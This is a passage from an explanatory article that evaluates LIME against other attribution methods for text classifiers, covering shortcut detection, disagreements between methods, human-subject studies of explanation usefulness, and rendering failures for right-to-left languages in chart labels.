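LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. LIME and HTA had similar ROC-AUC scores, but HTA did better on Cohen's d, which measures the gap between the average scores relative to their spread. A wider gap makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing in advance which names are shortcuts. HTA also needs only one pass through the model, while LIME runs the model on 3,000 altered reviews, but HTA requires access to the model's internals.

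This is some of the best evidence in LIME's favour on a neural language model, but the case suits LIME because the clue is a single name that pushes the score in one direction, which a linear surrogate can represent easily. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bastings and colleagues in which each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the method's settings. A clue that depends on two words together would be a harder test for LIME.

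The same design would also work for feature groups. A researcher could relabel some training posts so that long sentences predict stress, confirm that the classifier learned this, and check whether the sentence-structure group rises in the SP-LIME ranking.

### When methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same text's features differently, and no method consistently wins in comparisons on language models. LIME beat Integrated Gradients at finding actors' names but scored below it in the LIME-LLM study, which compared rankings with human labels. Leave-one-out came close to MExGen's version of LIME on summaries and answers. In the table from Kang and colleagues, KernelSHAP predicted the effects of random masks far worse than LIME did. Its R² on the longest reviews was −17.31, which means its squared errors averaged about 18 times those of a constant prediction.

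That last result is little evidence on whether Shapley values are wrong. They divide the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty texts among the words, and their sums don't have to match its output on half-empty texts. Kang and colleagues also make this point. The regression is the better choice for predicting what happens when half the words are removed, but Shapley values are better if the credits need to add up to the prediction.

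Two methods can therefore disagree about a ranking without either having failed, because both can be right about different masks, as with the three-word post. The next step is to find out what each method measures. If both are meant to measure the same thing, removing each candidate from the text and querying the model will often resolve the disagreement.

Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP can be just as hard to interpret, because both methods use altered inputs. If both replace absent features with zeros, both will exaggerate the importance of a readability index whose real values are far from zero. When two methods share a baseline, the second adds much less evidence than an independent method would.

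### Whether LIME helps people predict a model

An explanation that helps people understand a classifier should let them predict its output on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students gave more than 2,100 responses about neural networks that classified either the sentiment of film-review excerpts or people's incomes from census data.

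Students took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version, first without an explanation of the original input and then with one.

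The design avoided several flaws in earlier studies. Students never had to predict the model's output on an input they had seen explained, because a LIME explanation often gives that output away. Half the gain in such a study could come from seeing more examples, so Hase and Bansal compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. They also balanced the cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

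| Data | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Census data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME had no clear effect on text. The interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. None of the other four explanation methods clearly helped with text either.

The gain on census data was significant (p = 0.014), but it was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and data. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, so the result, though promising, needs repeating.

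If the difference between the two kinds of data is real, one likely reason is that the same census columns appear for every person. Learning that the model relies on capital gains helps with the next person, while learning that it relied on "dreadful" helps only if the next review contains that word. Feature groups also recur in every text, so group-level explanations might help people more than word-level ones, though Hase and Bansal didn't test this.

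#### Other studies with people

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews related experiments. In one, highlighted image regions didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures. In another, people could predict a model's output from explanations alone, and explanations based on attention or word removal were useful. These results may not conflict, because an explanation of the prediction people have to guess can reveal the answer without teaching them anything about the model.

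LIME does better when the task is to compare models. The crowd workers in the 2016 experiments used its explanations to pick the better of two classifiers and to remove misleading words. Predicting a classifier's output requires knowing how it weighs every word, but people can choose between two classifiers by spotting a few absurd ones. These results support using LIME for debugging, even if it doesn't let people predict a model's output.

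People may not notice when an explanation hasn't helped them. Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate the explanations, and the ratings didn't appear to predict how much an explanation helped with edited inputs. In a pilot study reported in *LIMEtree* (2020), people answered questions about an image classifier's behaviour. They all found LIME easy or very easy to use, but they did worse with it than with LIMEtree, a rival method that fits a decision tree. The paper concludes that they were overconfident. The study was small, was run by LIMEtree's developers, and used images divided into only three parts.

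Training also affects how well people understand LIME's explanations. In interviews for *Why model why?* (Dieber and Kirrane, 2020), people who hadn't used LIME before struggled to read its charts for a model that predicts rain. Hase and Bansal screened their students for understanding before testing them, so the students' results may be better than an untrained user would achieve.

### Labels that readers can't read

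An explanation can also fail when it is displayed, after LIME has computed the weights. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined LIME and SHAP charts for classifiers of hateful and offensive posts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The weights were valid, but the charts showed letters in the wrong order and, in the three languages that use Arabic script, separated letters that should join.

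To measure the damage, Zia and Malik rendered 200 feature words per language as chart labels, read them back with text-recognition software, and counted the edits needed to recover each original word. The character error rate is this count divided by the word's length, so zero means perfect recovery. The table shows the results with Matplotlib 3.10.8, the library that draws the charts.

| Language | Default labels | Common workaround | Zia and Malik's package |
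|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 |

The common workaround reshapes and reorders the letters before passing them to the chart. It fails for Urdu because it substitutes characters that the usual Urdu fonts don't contain. The remaining error of 0.361 in the last column comes mostly from the recognition software, which had an error rate of 0.374 on larger reference images of Urdu words. No human readers took part, so the study doesn't measure how many labels a fluent speaker could still work out.

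Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixes the default labels for Arabic and Persian. It also reverses the effect of the workaround in all four languages without raising an error, so upgrading may make readable charts unreadable. Zia and Malik's package works with both versions, but the bars still run from left to right.

This fault is in the drawing software, not in LIME's regression. A ranking of eight groups has only eight labels to check by eye. The risk is greater for a moderator who reviews word-level explanations of Urdu posts all day, because the chart can show a correct weight beside a word that nobody can identify.
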